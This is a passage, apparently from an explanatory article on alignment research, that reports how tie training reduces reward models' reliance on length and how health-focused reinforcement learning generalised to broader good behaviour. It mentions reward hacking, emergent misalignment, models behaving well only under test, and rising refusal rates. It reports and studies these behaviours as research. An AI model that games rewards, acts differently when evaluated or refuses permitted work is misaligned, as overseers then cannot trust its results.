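|---|---|---|
| The 100 comparisons | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 comparisons in the same proportions | 0.57 | 0.57 |
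| The 100 comparisons and 100 ties | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Only the 80 comparisons with a more accurate winner | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The gaps in this example are too large for the straight-line approximation to be accurate, so the figures show only the direction of each effect.

Moya and colleagues prove that a surface feature generally gets some weight if it is more common among winning answers or correlates with quality. Both conditions hold in the last row, but their effects cancel. The weight on length in the first row therefore comes from the 20 comparisons in which annotators chose an answer for its length alone.

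Ties help even more when accuracy and length are perfectly correlated. If the winner were more accurate and longer in all 100 comparisons, any two weights that add up to 1 would fit. Adding a single tie would force the weight on length to zero in this calculation. The tie plays the same role as one labelled photograph of a cow on sand. To create such a tie, someone has to know which feature to vary and how to vary it without changing the quality of the answer.

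Some ties are also more useful for training than others. A model that gives both answers the same score learns nothing from the pair, so in *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) choose the ties on which the model's scores differ most. They tested this on a one-billion-parameter language model that recommended hotels. Price, distance and star rating largely determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, were positively correlated with quality in training and negatively correlated with it in the test. The model was 92.1% accurate with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a second task, which tested whether the model preferred safe answers regardless of how many emojis they contained, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

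In both tasks, the researchers controlled the misleading features and could change them exactly. With ordinary preference data, it is harder to be sure that two answers are equally good. One objection, in a discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the first paper, was that people can judge only what looks good. The reply was that training on ties cannot take a model beyond what looks good on careful inspection, but can make it rely less on what looks good at a glance. This is an improvement, but it would not enable a model to distinguish happy humans from perfectly faked videos of them.

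### Good behaviour that carries over from health

Pretraining may sometimes favour the broader and better hypothesis. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with conversations about health. Rewards in these conversations favoured traits such as truthfulness, caution about risks and openness to correction. A comparison model trained on only the usual data, with the same amount of computing power.

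The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points higher. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on one evaluation. On programming tasks that could not be completed honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

The health conversations were consistent with at least two goals, "behave well when the subject is health" and "behave well". The model's behaviour moved towards the second, although nothing in the health data required it. Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that such traits belong to a general persona that training can strengthen as a whole. In emergent misalignment, bad behaviour spreads in the same way, so broad generalisation can also be harmful.

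The rewards mattered more than the conversations' subject matter. In a related experiment with conversations from many fields, rewarding good behaviour significantly improved results on 7 of 10 evaluations, while rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations significantly improved none. The model trained for good behaviour also refused more often, in 23.9% of alignment tests compared with 13.2%. The extra refusals do not explain most of the gains, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that neither model refused.

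This approach needs a lot of information about what designers want, since every training conversation comes with written criteria for a good answer. It produces one model rather than a list of alternatives. The training also doesn't distinguish between some goals, because "be honest" and "give answers that meet a grader's idea of honesty" lead to the same answers whenever the grader is right. Some of the evaluations used real user conversations, which makes it less likely that the model was behaving well only for a test, but graders still had to score the answers.

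The trained behaviour was also fairly hard to undo. After further training on bad medical advice, the model trained for good behaviour in many fields lost 0.08 on a general test of misalignment, while a model with no prior reinforcement learning lost 0.36. Reinforcement learning of any kind might account for part of that difference. Such persistence is useful when a model has learned the intended goal, but it would make a wrong goal harder to correct. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn against locking in undesired personas.
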